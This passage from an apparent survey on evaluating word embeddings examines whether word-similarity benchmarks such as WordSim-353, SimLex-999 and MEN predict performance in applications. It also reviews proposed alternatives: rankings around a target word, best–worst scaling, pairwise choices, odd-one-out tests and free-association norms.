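The classifier wasn't trained on the human ratings, so its higher scores suggest that BERT's averaged vectors already contained information about similarity that cosine doesn't capture. But training also lets the classifier weight dimensions differently, and part of the gain may come from giving less weight to the dominant ones. Comparing Word Confusion with cosine after removing those dimensions would help separate the two effects.

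Ranjan's prompts change the vectors but not the model that computes them. A space or the word "meaning" adds no facts about cups and mugs, so when ρ rises by 0.2, the model must already have encoded information that the bare word did not bring out. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about similarity, unless the researcher has also tried other inputs and other ways to compare the vectors. But if a search engine sends bare keywords to voyage-3 and ranks the results by cosine, the near-zero score is more relevant to its users than the 0.587 that the model can reach with a prompt.

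## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in applications

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast the results people care about, as an entrance exam should forecast how students do at university. For a word-similarity benchmark, that result is how well a system performs when it uses the embedding. To check this, researchers score several embeddings on the benchmark and in an application, then correlate the two sets of scores.

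When a study correlates benchmark scores with performance in applications, its sample size is the number of embeddings it compares, even if the benchmark has thousands of word pairs. Most studies have compared between five and 21 embeddings. To be significant at the 5% level, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 with six embeddings, and a Pearson correlation has to reach about 0.43 with 21. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) criticized the continued lack of thorough research on whether benchmark scores predict performance in applications.

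### Six embeddings and two applications

Schnabel and colleagues tested six embeddings, each with 50 numbers per word, in two applications. In noun-phrase chunking, a program marks where phrases such as "the old car" begin and end. In sentiment classification, it decides whether a film review is favourable. The researchers expected chunking to depend more on grammar and sentiment classification more on meaning. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for both applications.

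| Embedding | WordSim-353 (ρ) | Film reviews | Chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (CBOW version) | 0.640 | 75.78 | 93.93 |
| GloVe | 0.548 | 74.87 | 93.93 |
| TSCCA | 0.544 | 75.02 | 94.09 |
| Collobert and Weston | 0.498 | 72.37 | 94.12 |
| Hellinger PCA | 0.329 | 69.45 | 93.96 |
| Random projections | 0.195 | 62.95 | 93.90 |
| No embedding | – | 88.90 | 93.78 |

Schnabel and colleagues didn't calculate correlations, but in their results, WordSim-353 scores correlate strongly with performance on the film reviews (ρ = 0.94) and hardly at all with performance on chunking (ρ = 0.06).

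Both results are weaker than they look. The correlation of 0.94 is partly due to the last two embeddings, which did badly on nearly every test of meaning. Among the other four, ρ is 0.8, which could easily be due to chance. A system that only counted the words in each review also beat every embedding by at least 13 points, so none of the six was a good choice for this task. In chunking, the best and worst embeddings are only 0.22 points apart, which leaves little difference for a benchmark to predict.

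*Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations* (2016) found the same pattern with a different test, which uses embeddings to identify the word that doesn't belong in a group. Scores on this test correlated above 0.97 with scores on the film reviews and hardly at all with scores on chunking. But the study reused Schnabel and colleagues' embeddings and application scores, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings.

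### QVEC and 21 embeddings

*Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues, 2015) used a larger sample and proposed a measure, QVEC, that needs no similarity ratings. QVEC uses a collection of texts in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each noun and verb. WordNet sorts these senses into 41 broad categories. For each of 4,199 words, Tsvetkov and colleagues calculated the share of its uses in each category. For example, 31% of the uses of *duck* are in the animal category and 69% are in motion, while *chicken* is 33% animal and 67% food.

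Each category therefore has one number for every word, and so does each dimension of the embedding. QVEC matches each dimension with the category it correlates with most strongly, and adds up these correlations:

$$\text{QVEC} = \sum_i \max_j\, r(x_i, s_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of the words' values in dimension *i*, $s_j$ is the list of their shares in category *j*, and *r* is the Pearson correlation. A dimension with no positive correlation adds nothing, and one category can match several dimensions. The idea is that an embedding is useful if its dimensions carry information that linguists recognise, and that a few meaningless dimensions do little harm.

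QVEC has two faults. Its score rises with the number of dimensions, so it can only compare embeddings of the same size. Rotating all the vectors together also changes the score, although every cosine stays the same. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016) corrected both faults with QVEC-CCA, which finds the weighted sum of dimensions and the weighted sum of categories that correlate most strongly with each other.

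The two studies correlated all these measures with performance in five applications. Three concern meaning: telling apart documents from related newsgroups, such as baseball and hockey, detecting metaphors, and classifying film reviews. Two concern grammar: labelling parts of speech, and parsing, or working out how the words of a sentence depend on each other. For the grammar applications, the QVEC measures used parts of speech instead of categories of meaning.

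| Measure | Newsgroups | Metaphors | Film reviews | Parts of speech | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.46 | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| MEN | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.32 | 0.51 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| QVEC | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| QVEC-CCA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

Faruqui and colleagues cite the 2015 results as evidence that word similarity does not correlate strongly with performance in applications. That overstates the case for the first three columns, where every correlation is positive and MEN does about as well as QVEC on newsgroups. But 15 of the 21 embeddings are three runs each of five versions of word2vec, so the study effectively compares eleven methods. With eleven independent embeddings, a correlation would have to reach 0.60 to be significant, and MEN's 0.76 is the only benchmark correlation in those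 three columns that does.

QVEC clearly did better on metaphors and film reviews, though the result for reviews depends on the size of the vectors. The Spearman correlation between QVEC and the reviews was 0.78 with 300 dimensions, the size used in the table, but 0.32 with 50 and 0.60 with 1,000. QVEC may also favour embeddings that include information from WordNet, since it is built on WordNet's categories. A version of GloVe adjusted with WordNet came first on QVEC and sixth on the reviews.

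(The 2015 paper also lists a score of 90.0 on the reviews for one version of word2vec. This must be a misprint, because the same paper ranks that version below one that scored 81.2. A score of about 81 reproduces the correlation of 0.87 that the paper gives for these figures, while 90.0 would lower it to 0.60.)

Tsvetkov and colleagues say their measures consistently had moderate to high correlations with the two grammatical applications. But the correlation of 0.23 for parts of speech is low and barely above SimLex-999's 0.20, and WordSim-353 predicted parsing better than either of their measures in the table. The similarity benchmarks were inconsistent, though, with WordSim-353's correlations ranging from −0.38 to 0.68.

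### Whether SimLex-999 is an exception

Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, tested whether scores on *SimLex-999*, which Korhonen had helped to create, predict performance in applications. They trained word2vec nine times on the same 3.8 billion words, changing only the context window, which ranged from one word on each side to thirty. They then used the vectors in three applications that label words in sentences: part-of-speech tagging, chunking, and finding the names of people, places and organisations.

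| Test | Window of 1 | Window of 5 | Window of 30 | ρ with chunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.621 | 0.673 | 0.698 | −0.90 |
| MEN | 0.671 | 0.704 | 0.724 | −0.98 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.271 | 1.00 |
| Chunking (F1) | 91.4 | 90.5 | 86.0 | |
| Parts of speech (% correct) | 96.9 | 96.7 | 95.3 | |
| Names (F1) | 85.2 | 84.7 | 83.7 | |

*SimLex-999* correlated at 0.98 with part-of-speech tagging and 0.85 with finding names. Six of the eight benchmarks in the main comparison correlated negatively with all three applications, so Chiu and colleagues concluded that choosing an embedding at random would be better than relying on them. The remaining benchmark, MTurk-771, had weak positive correlations of 0.27 to 0.37. (Their table of correlations contains some errors. For Rare Words and chunking, for example, it gives −0.57, while their scores give −0.42. The corrections don't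 change any signs.)

Chiu and colleagues attribute the result to the tendency of wide windows to capture relatedness, which raises scores on most of the lists. A narrow window captures how a word functions in a sentence, which matters more for labelling words. To check this explanation, they compared the two subsets of WordSim-353 made by Agirre and colleagues. From the narrowest window to the widest, ρ rose from 0.54 to 0.65 on the relatedness subset but only from 0.75 to 0.78 on the similarity subset. This fits the explanation, though the wide window still did better on the similarity subset, perhaps because that subset kept the original WordSim-353 ratings.

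The near-perfect correlations are weaker evidence than they seem that *SimLex-999* predicts application performance. The nine embeddings differ only in window size, and both the *SimLex-999* score and the application scores fall almost without interruption as the window widens. Any other quantity that falls steadily as the window widens would predict the application scores just as well. Ranking the embeddings from narrowest window to widest, without any human ratings, also gives a ρ of 1.00 with chunking.

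The advantage mostly disappears when the embeddings come from different methods. *SimLex-999* scores correlated at only 0.20 with part-of-speech tagging performance across Tsvetkov and colleagues' 21 embeddings, compared with 0.98 here. The benchmark may be useful for choosing a window size for this kind of application, but not for choosing a method.

The failure of the other benchmarks still matters in practice. A developer who used WordSim-353 to choose the window size would pick 25 words, which scores highest on that benchmark, and would get 86.9 in chunking instead of the 91.4 possible with a window of one. The difference might be smaller in a finished system, because many systems adjust the word vectors to the task. Chiu and colleagues kept the vectors fixed while training the labelling programs, to bring out the differences between embeddings.

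Results for multilingual embeddings are also discouraging. *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2016) compared 17 embeddings of English, Italian and Danish. Scores on word similarity across languages had a correlation of 0.39 with performance in classifying documents and 0.01 with performance in parsing. Neither correlation is statistically significant with so few embeddings.

### Embeddings made for similarity or for relatedness

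An embedding that places *table* near *chair* can help a program recognise an article about furniture, but it could also lead a translation program to translate *table* into French as *chaise* (chair). If applications need different notions of closeness, an embedding made for one notion should help some applications more than others. Kiela, Hill and Clark (2015) tested this in *Specializing Word Embeddings for Similarity or Relatedness*.

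Kiela and colleagues trained word2vec on eight billion words, along with either synonyms from a thesaurus or free associations from the Florida collection. Some versions learned from the text and the extra information together, while others learned from the text first and the extra information afterwards. They then tested the versions on the TOEFL synonym questions and on sorting 33,226 news articles by topic.

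| Training | SimLex-999 | MEN | Synonyms (% correct) | News topics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.31 | 0.68 | 77.50 | 83.96 |
| Text with all associations | 0.42 | 0.67 | 66.25 | 84.82 |
| Text with all synonyms | 0.44 | 0.60 | 80.00 | 83.56 |
| Text, then associations | 0.35 | 0.71 | 80.00 | 84.56 |
| Text, then synonyms | 0.47 | 0.69 | 88.75 | 84.55 |

Training the embedding on synonyms after training it on text raised the share of correct answers from 77.50% to 88.75%, or nine more of the 80 questions. This is good evidence that an embedding made for similarity is better at finding synonyms. But the program answers these questions by choosing the option with the highest cosine similarity, so the task is closer to another intrinsic test than to an application.

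The evidence for relatedness is weaker. The best embedding for classifying news by topic was trained on text and word associations together, and it beat the matching thesaurus version by 1.26 points, or about 400 articles. When the extra training came after the text, associations beat synonyms by only 0.01 points, or about three articles. Kiela and colleagues also used another method to adjust finished vectors, but got only about 80% with either source, below plain word2vec. The method of adding the information mattered more than the choice between associations and synonyms.

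Their scores can also be used to test whether the benchmarks predict task performance, though they didn't report such a test. Across the nine embeddings they used on both tasks, *MEN* scores correlate with scores on the news topics at only ρ = 0.11, and *SimLex-999* scores correlate with scores on the synonym questions at only 0.30, even though each benchmark measures the notion its task is supposed to need. Training on text with all associations raised the *SimLex-999* score from 0.31 to 0.42, but the embedding then answered nine fewer synonym questions correctly, possibly because 900 of the *SimLex-999* pairs come from the same Florida collection. Learning from that collection may have separated these pairs from the 99 unassociated ones without helping to distinguish synonyms from other associates.

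### An application close to word similarity

Faruqui and colleagues suggest that word similarity might be expected to predict performance on tasks that explicitly involve similar meanings, such as recognising paraphrases. Bakarov, Suvorov and Sochenkov (2018), in *The Limitations of Cross-language Word Embeddings Evaluation*, tested this with five embeddings that place English and Russian words in one space. The task was to decide whether an English sentence and a Russian one were paraphrases. They averaged each sentence's word vectors and gave a classifier only the cosine between the two averages, so the application used nearly the same calculation as a benchmark.

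Bakarov and colleagues also translated existing benchmarks into twelve lists of English–Russian word pairs, which three bilingual volunteers rated again. The ranking of the embeddings varied from list to list and differed from their ranking on the paraphrase task. The embedding with the lowest paraphrase score (0.77, against 0.82 to 0.86 for the rest) came first by a wide margin on two small lists of verbs. The embedding with the highest paraphrase score tied for last on the list based on Rubenstein and Goodenough's nouns. Their short answer was that intrinsic scores can't be used to estimate performance in applications.

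The study is too small to settle the matter. With five embeddings, only a perfect match between two rankings, or a perfect reversal, is statistically significant. The five also scored within 0.03 of each other on the translated *SimLex-999*, so their order there may be due to chance. The results may also contain copying errors. Bakarov and colleagues say that one list, from a 2017 competition, ranked the embeddings much as the application did, but the scores in their table give a correlation of about −0.7 between the two. Three of that list's five scores are identical to those for *SimLex-999*.

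### Testing embeddings on the intended task

Until someone finds a better intrinsic test, Faruqui and colleagues recommend comparing embeddings on the task they are meant for. They accept that different tasks will produce different rankings and don't regard this as a problem, because embeddings capture different kinds of information, each useful for different tasks. Schnabel and colleagues go further and advise people who want good performance on a task to train the embedding for that task.

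Another reason to expect benchmark and application scores to differ is that cosine combines the entries of a vector in a fixed way, whereas the programs in most of these studies learn how much weight to give each entry. A classifier could learn to ignore an entry that distorts the cosine, like the large one in the earlier example of *tea* and *lorry*, and the embedding would then work well despite a poor similarity score.

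Bakarov agrees that if an embedding has only one use, it is best to test it on that task. But many developers publish embeddings for others to use however they like, and Bakarov thinks applied tests can't give these embeddings a general score either, because scores on different tasks don't correlate.

Bakarov bases the claim about correlations on Schnabel and colleagues' study, which has only two applications. Its scores for chunking and film reviews correlate at ρ = 0.20. In Chiu and colleagues' study, however, the rankings of the nine embeddings were very similar across three applications, with correlations of at least 0.85 between chunking and the other two. This suggests that a result on one task can be informative about closely related tasks. It doesn't show that results are similar across applications in general, because all three tasks involve labelling words and the embeddings differed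 only in window size.

Tests on applications also take longer, since one has to train a system for every embedding. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze point out in *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* that a better score on a task doesn't explain why one embedding beat another, and that peculiarities of individual tasks can lead to contradictory results. Averaging over many tasks still requires choosing which tasks to include. An average of three labelling tasks and one topic task would favour narrow windows simply because it includes more labelling tasks.

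Batchkarov and colleagues keep word similarity as an early check but place more weight on results in applications. The check seems able to catch very poor embeddings. In Schnabel and colleagues' study, for example, random projections had the lowest WordSim-353 score and came last among the embeddings in both applications. But developers also choose settings such as the window size at this stage, and Chiu and colleagues found that most benchmarks gave higher scores to window sizes that did worse in applications.

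The correlations give little support to Hill and colleagues' view that similarity is a good proxy when an embedding's use is unknown. In Tsvetkov and colleagues' study, MEN, which measures relatedness, predicted performance slightly better than *SimLex-999* did in all three applications that concern meaning, though the differences are too small to show that relatedness is the better proxy. *SimLex-999* was the better predictor in Chiu and colleagues' study, which varied only the window size. A developer who doesn't know how an embedding will be used would learn more from testing it on a few different applications, and reporting the results separately, than from either list alone.

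### From word lists to suites of tasks

Chiu and colleagues and Batchkarov and colleagues presented their criticisms at a 2016 workshop on evaluating vector representations. The series soon turned to sentences. Rogers, Drozd and colleagues (2019) report in *The Third Workshop on Evaluating Vector Space Representations for NLP* that the 2017 workshop included a competition on judging whether one sentence follows from another, which developed into GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks. There was no workshop in 2018, and the organisers asked on their slide for that year, "Do we even need word embeddings".

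The best-known suite for today's text-embedding models is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). It was released in 2022 with 58 datasets for eight kinds of task, including search, sorting texts into categories, grouping texts by topic and matching translations. It has no word-similarity task, but it does include sentence similarity, which is scored the same way. In the original tests, no model was best at everything, which supports Bakarov's doubts about a single general score. An expanded version from 2025 has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and adds searches through long documents and computer code. Researchers who want word-similarity scores for such models can still run the older lists themselves, as Ranjan did in 2025.

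*Just Rank* (2022) tested whether similarity scores predict performance in applications, using as many embeddings as its researchers could collect. They left out similarity lists with fewer than 200 pairs, whose scores depend too much on chance, and compared the rest with results on SentEval, a standard set of sentence tasks. They represented each sentence as an unordered collection of words to keep the focus on the word vectors. Similarity scores again did not correlate well with performance in applications. The researchers still argue for keeping the similarity tests, because the tests measure how closely an embedding matches people's sense of which words are related.

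## Proposed replacements for similarity ratings

A rater has to turn an impression of two words into a number, on a scale that must also fit hundreds of quite different pairs. Several researchers think raters should not be asked to do this. Some collect human judgments as rankings or choices instead. Others use responses that people give without judging similarity, such as free associations and reading times. More recently, researchers have had language models do the rating.

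### Ranking words around one target

Avraham and Goldberg thought that *SimLex-999* had dealt with the confusion between similarity and relatedness, but they found four faults that it shares with older benchmarks. One is the rating scale, which is prone to biases that a ranking would avoid. MEN avoids the scale by comparing each word pair with 50 randomly chosen pairs, but this takes a lot of work and makes the scores depend partly on chance.

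Another fault is that raters score different relations on the same scale. *SimLex-999*'s raters knew that opposites should score low, but not how low. Avraham and Goldberg report scores of 0.55 for *smart–dumb* and 2.38 for *winter–summer*. A gap of about this size reflects a real difference in similarity elsewhere on the list, as between *cab–taxi* (9.2) and *cab–car* (7.42). But it's hard to say whether winter is more like summer than smart is like dumb, so an embedding shouldn't lose points for ranking those two pairs in the opposite order.

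The same problem arises within a single relation when the pairs share no word. *Cat–pet* and *winter–season* each pair a thing with a broader category, and Avraham and Goldberg think it unnatural to ask which pair is more similar. People can more easily say whether a cat is closer to *pet* or to *animal*. The last fault is that the Spearman correlation makes no distinction between an order that nearly all raters support and one that barely half support.

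One proposed redesign uses a separate ranking for each target word. Raters order a few words that all have the same chosen relation to the target. For *singer* and its hypernyms, these might be *musician*, *performer*, *artist* and *person*. The dataset also includes distractors, which are related to the target in some other way (*dancer*, *song*), and a random word (*laptop*). Raters don't see these, and the designers count every word with the chosen relation as closer to the target than any distractor or random word.

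To score an embedding, one goes through the comparisons one at a time. Let *R* be the share of raters who put word $w_1$ closer to the target than $w_2$, and let δ be 1 if the embedding does the same and −1 if it doesn't. Then

$$s = \delta(2R - 1), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\sum \max(s, 0)}{\sum |s|}$$

A comparison has a weight of 0 if raters split evenly on it and 1 if they all agree. The table uses Avraham and Goldberg's example for *singer*, with results from a hypothetical embedding.

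| Which is closer to *singer*? | Share choosing the first | Weight | Embedding's choice | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *person* or *musician* | 0.1 | 0.8 | *musician* | 0.8 |
| *artist* or *person* | 0.8 | 0.6 | *artist* | 0.6 |
| *musician* or *performer* | 0.6 | 0.2 | *performer* | 0 |
| *musician* or *song* | 1.0 | 1.0 | *song* | 0 |
| *musician* or *laptop* | 1.0 | 1.0 | *musician* | 1.0 |

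The embedding earns 2.4 of a possible 3.6 points, a score of 0.67. Correcting its mistake about *performer*, where people are divided, would raise the score only to 0.72, while correcting the one about *song* would raise it to 0.94. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the useful part of the scale starts there.

Avraham and Goldberg tried the method on two datasets of Hebrew nouns. One uses hypernyms as the chosen relation and has 75 target words and 476 pairs. The other uses cohyponyms and has 30 target words and 207 pairs. Between 18 and 20 people ordered the words for each target, after seeing an example of the intended kind of similarity. They used word2vec embeddings trained on the Hebrew Wikipedia.

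| | Hypernyms | Cohyponyms |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two raters | 0.646 | 0.659 |
| word2vec, Spearman correlation | 0.451 | 0.587 |
| word2vec, new score | 0.718 | 0.864 |
| Only comparisons that raters made | 0.763 | 0.822 |
| Only comparisons with distractors | 0.625 | 0.833 |
| Only comparisons with random words | 0.864 | 0.967 |

Agreement between Avraham and Goldberg's raters is hardly higher than in *SimLex-999*, where it was 0.61 for nouns and 0.67 for the whole list. They call their figures high given that their raters had no trivial pairs to order. This is a reasonable argument, since pairs like *noon–string* raise agreement on the older lists. But nobody rated the same Hebrew words on an ordinary scale, so we can't tell from the trial whether the new task made people agree more.

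The breakdown by type of comparison is more useful because it shows a weakness that a single correlation would have hidden. When hypernyms were compared with distractors, word2vec scored only 0.625, not far above guessing, so it often put a distractor such as *song* closer to the target than a category the target belongs to. Comparing only pairs that share a target also answers part of Schnabel and colleagues' objection that cosines from different words' rankings may not be on the same scale.

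However, raters decided only a minority of the comparisons. The sizes that Avraham and Goldberg give imply that 753 of the 1,063 comparisons in the hypernym dataset set a hypernym against a distractor or a random word. All of these count at full weight and are decided by the designers' rule that the hypernym should be closer, which is sometimes doubtful. The rule penalises an embedding for putting *dancer* closer to *singer* than *person* is, although singers and dancers are both performers and many people would also judge *dancer* closer. In a cohyponym dataset, *dancer* would be a correct answer. Avraham and Goldberg accept that the right relation depends on the task, so anyone using the method has to choose a relation for the score to be meaningful.

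### Choosing the best and worst of four

Comparing all 999 pairs of *SimLex-999* with each other would take nearly half a million questions. Best–worst scaling gets more information from each question by showing people four items and asking which has the most of some quality and which has the least. Suppose the four are *cup–mug*, *cup–coffee*, *train–car* and *king–cabbage*. Someone who picks *cup–mug* as the most similar and *king–cabbage* as the least similar has settled five of the six comparisons. Only the order of *cup–coffee* and *train–car* remains unknown, and answers to other sets of four can help determine it.

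In *Big BiRD*, Asaadi, Mohammad and Kiritchenko (2019) used this method on 3,345 pairs with at least one two-word phrase, such as *ageing population* and *ageing society*. Each pair appeared in about eight sets of four, and at least eight people judged each set. A pair's score is the share of times people chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

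To check reliability, they randomly split the answers to each set of four into two halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated them. The correlation averaged 0.937 over 100 splits. Because this figure compares two averages, it should be compared with WordSim-353's reliability of about 0.95, not with the agreement between two raters. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.97 for the full set of best–worst answers. The effort was also similar, with about 17 answers per pair compared with 13 or 16 ratings per pair in WordSim-353. The split slightly overstates reliability because both halves use the same sets of four, so any effect that pairs shown together have on each other is present in both.

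A direct comparison with a rating scale is better evidence for best–worst scaling. In an earlier experiment cited by Asaadi and colleagues, Kiritchenko and Mohammad used both methods to collect judgments of how positive or negative words are, and found best–worst scaling more reliable.

Best–worst scaling fixes problems with the rating scale, but problems with the question remain. Asaadi and colleagues asked which pair was closest in meaning or most related, so raters had to decide for themselves whether to favor similar pairs such as *cup–mug* or related ones such as *cup–coffee*. Raters also still have to compare pairs that have different relations and no word in common. The instructions do resolve the old problem of which word senses to compare, by telling raters to use the closest meanings of the two terms. Even so, *adult female–amazon* got a fairly low score, probably because few people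 think of *amazon* as a word for a woman.

The phrases also reveal an error that lists of single words can't. Of the simple ways to represent a phrase, adding the vectors of its two words worked best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the human scores. But the sum is the same in either order, so *traffic light* and *light traffic* get identical vectors and a cosine of 1, although people judged the two phrases largely unrelated.

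### Choosing between two pairs

It is even simpler to ask people which of two pairs is more similar. In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) built a public benchmark from such choices. They took the words from *SimLex-999*, discarded the scores and shuffled the words into new pairs. Each of 115 volunteers then made 25 choices, some involving only words, some only pictures, and some pairs of a word and a picture.

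On comparisons made by exactly two people, the two agreed 53% of the time (kappa = 0.056). On those made by exactly three, kappa was 0.077. Li and colleagues attribute the low kappas partly to the balance between the two answers, which they say raises the agreement expected by chance, but with two options, chance agreement is lowest when people choose both equally often.

A better explanation is that these figures come almost entirely from comparisons that mix words and pictures. The 672 mixed comparisons averaged fewer than 1.4 judgments each, while the 100 comparisons between words had about nine each. The comparisons with at least six judgments must nearly all use only words or only pictures, and for these the published variances imply that two people agreed roughly 60% of the time.

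This is still low, probably because of the shuffling. Two words drawn at random usually have little to do with each other, so people often had to choose the more similar of two pairs of unrelated words. Asking for a choice removes the rating scale, but it can't help much when neither pair's words are obviously similar.

The low agreement also affects what the benchmark shows about embeddings. Text-only models matched people's choices between 57% and 69% of the time, with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scoring highest. Li and colleagues conclude that embeddings match human judgment only partially, but 69% is not a bad result if two people agree only about 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons between words, that figure also has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

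People's choices among unrelated words are not random, however. In *Predicting human similarity judgments with distributional models*, De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro (2016) asked 40 native English speakers to pick the two most related words from sets of three nouns with little connection, such as *cloud*, *tennis* and *surgeon*. The third word gives some context for judging the other two. Over 100 such sets, the share of people choosing each pair correlated at 0.74 with predictions based on free associations, far higher than guessing would produce. With 40 answers per set, individual differences largely average out, as they do with ratings.

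### Finding the odd word out

Questions with a clear answer avoid most disagreement. In *Find the word that does not belong*, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2016) adapted the odd-one-out vocabulary question. Their dataset has eight topics, each with eight words that belong and eight that don't. The outliers vary in how close they are to the topic. For big cats, they range from *dog* and *mouse*, through *savanna* and *jungle*, to *day* and *car*. Each question adds one outlier to its topic's eight words, which gives 64 questions of nine words each across the dataset.

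To answer a question with an embedding, one leaves out each word in turn, averages the cosines between the remaining words, and chooses the word whose removal leaves the highest average. In an invented three-word example, the cosine is 0.7 for *lion* and *tiger*, 0.5 for *lion* and *savanna*, and 0.3 for *tiger* and *savanna*. Removing *savanna* leaves 0.7, removing *tiger* leaves 0.5 and removing *lion* leaves 0.3, so the answer is *savanna*, which is correct. If the cosine for *lion* and *savanna* were 0.8, the answer would wrongly be *tiger*.

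Eight people answered eight questions each and got 63 of the 64 right, or all 64 when they could search the web. The best embedding, a version of word2vec, got 73.4% right. GloVe got between 40.6% and 56.3%, depending on its training text. Some errors came from confusing relatedness with similarity, such as accepting *software* as an IT company or *Bundesliga*, the German football league, as a football team. Others came from rare words such as *lynx*, and from names with other meanings, such as the car maker *Smart*.

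Camacho-Collados and Navigli contrast the 98.4% with the much lower agreement on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, but the figures aren't comparable. The 98.4% is the share of people who found the answer that the question's writer intended, and writers can choose topics where the answer is obvious. Similarity raters would also agree almost perfectly if they only had to say whether *cup–mug* or *king–cabbage* is more similar.

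The test has clear answers, but it can't show whether an embedding places *lion* closer to *tiger* than to *lynx*. Many of the questions test knowledge of football clubs, companies and apostles more than the meanings of ordinary words. The 64 questions draw on only eight topics, so one poor vector for *lynx* affects every question about big cats. But the test does isolate category membership well. *Using the Outlier Detection Task to Evaluate Distributional Semantic Models* reports that embeddings trained on grammatical contexts generally did better on it than those trained on plain neighbouring words, in both English and Portuguese, as one would expect of a test of similarity.

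Bakarov describes a version by Schnabel and colleagues in which people, rather than the embedding, look for the odd word out. They see a word, its two nearest neighbours in the embedding and one random word. The embedding scores higher the more often they pick the random word. This tests the neighbours an embedding produces instead of a fixed list of words, but every new embedding needs new human answers.

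### Free associations as a yardstick

Vulić, Kiela and Korhonen (2017), in *Evaluation by Association*, proposed testing embeddings against free associations. People can give these without a definition of similarity or a rating scale, and the resulting numbers have an obvious meaning. In the Florida collection, 42 of the 156 people who saw *lunch* answered *dinner*, which gives a strength of 0.269. As Vulić, Kiela and Korhonen point out, it's much less clear what a similarity rating of 7.69 means.

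Because associations depend on which word comes first, Vulić, Kiela and Korhonen give each cue word its own ranked list of responses and treat the embedding like a search engine. The cue is the query, and the embedding should return the strongest associates first. One of their measures adds up the strengths of the returned words, counting later words for less:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2^{f_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

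Here $f_i$ is the association strength of the word in place *i*, or 0 if nobody gave that response. Dividing by the best possible total puts the result between 0 and 1.

The three strongest responses to *lunch* are *dinner* (0.269), *food* (0.205) and *eat* (0.083). If an embedding ranks *dinner* first, a word that nobody gave second and *food* third, its total is 0.28. The ideal order gives 0.33, so the embedding scores 0.85. The actual measure uses the first 100 words. Unlike a benchmark of fixed pairs, it penalises an embedding for placing unconnected words among a word's close neighbours.

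Association strength may not measure meaning. Antonyms in *SimLex-999* are more strongly associated than synonyms, so an embedding that followed the associations would tend to place *good* closer to *evil* than *car* to *automobile*. Vulić, Kiela and Korhonen see the test mainly as a way to study human thought, and secondarily as a guide to how well embeddings will perform in applications.

De Deyne and colleagues turned word associations into vectors. They asked volunteers for three responses to each cue instead of one, because nearly everyone's first response to *umbrella* is *rain*, and weaker links don't appear if people give only one. Over 85,000 people took part, and each of about 10,000 cue words received at least 300 responses. In the simpler version of the method, a word's vector records how often people gave each response to it, adjusted so that responses common to many cues count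 for less. Two words are then close if they prompt the same responses, even if neither prompts the other.

The second version adds indirect links. Let *P* be a table of the shares in which each cue leads to each response. Multiplying *P* by itself gives the links that take two steps, multiplying again gives those that take three, and the method adds them all up with shrinking weights:

$$G = I + \alpha P + \alpha^2 P^2 + \dots = (I - \alpha P)^{-1}$$

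Here *I* links each word to itself and α is 0.75. If half of the responses to *tiger* were *stripes* and 40% of the responses to *stripes* were *zebra*, the path through *stripes* would add 0.75² × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.11, to the link from *tiger* to *zebra*. In the real data, nobody answered *zebra* to *tiger*, but indirect links connected the two words.

De Deyne and colleagues compared both versions with word2vec trained on about two billion words of film subtitles, news, fiction and web pages. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human judgments.

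| Human judgments | word2vec | Associations | Associations with indirect links |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SimLex-999* | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| WordSim-353, similarity subset | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness subset | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| MEN | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sets of three unrelated nouns | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The result for *SimLex-999* is the most surprising, since Hill and colleagues designed that list to separate similarity from association. But the cosine between two association vectors measures how much the words' associations overlap, not how strongly the words are associated with each other. *Cup* and *mug* can have similar vectors because both make people think of coffee and tea.

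De Deyne and colleagues argue that associations reflect what people know more directly than text does, because writers leave out what everyone takes for granted. *Yellow* is a strong associate of *banana*, but people seldom write "yellow banana", since most bananas are yellow.

More recent data from German support this only in part. Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026), in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, published responses to 5,877 cue words, collected from about 22,000 participants between 2012 and 2025. Vectors made from these associations had an average Pearson correlation of 0.73 with six sets of human ratings, mostly of relatedness. Text embeddings averaged 0.52 (BGE-M3) and 0.49 (fastText). However, BGE-M3 received each word on its own, which Ranjan found can considerably lower the scores of such models.

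In contrast, fastText did better than associations when Aeschbach and colleagues predicted ratings of single words, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. FastText explained 67% of the variation on average, associations explained 60%, and the two together explained 72%, so each contains information about words that the other lacks.

Both studies use ratings as the standard for judging associations, so their results don't show that associations would make a better standard. If anything, the results support the ratings, because people produce closely matching rankings of word pairs in two very different tasks, answering with the first words that come to mind and moving a slider. This is what one would expect if both tasks reflect something real about how people understand words.

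### Reaction times, eye movements and brain recordings

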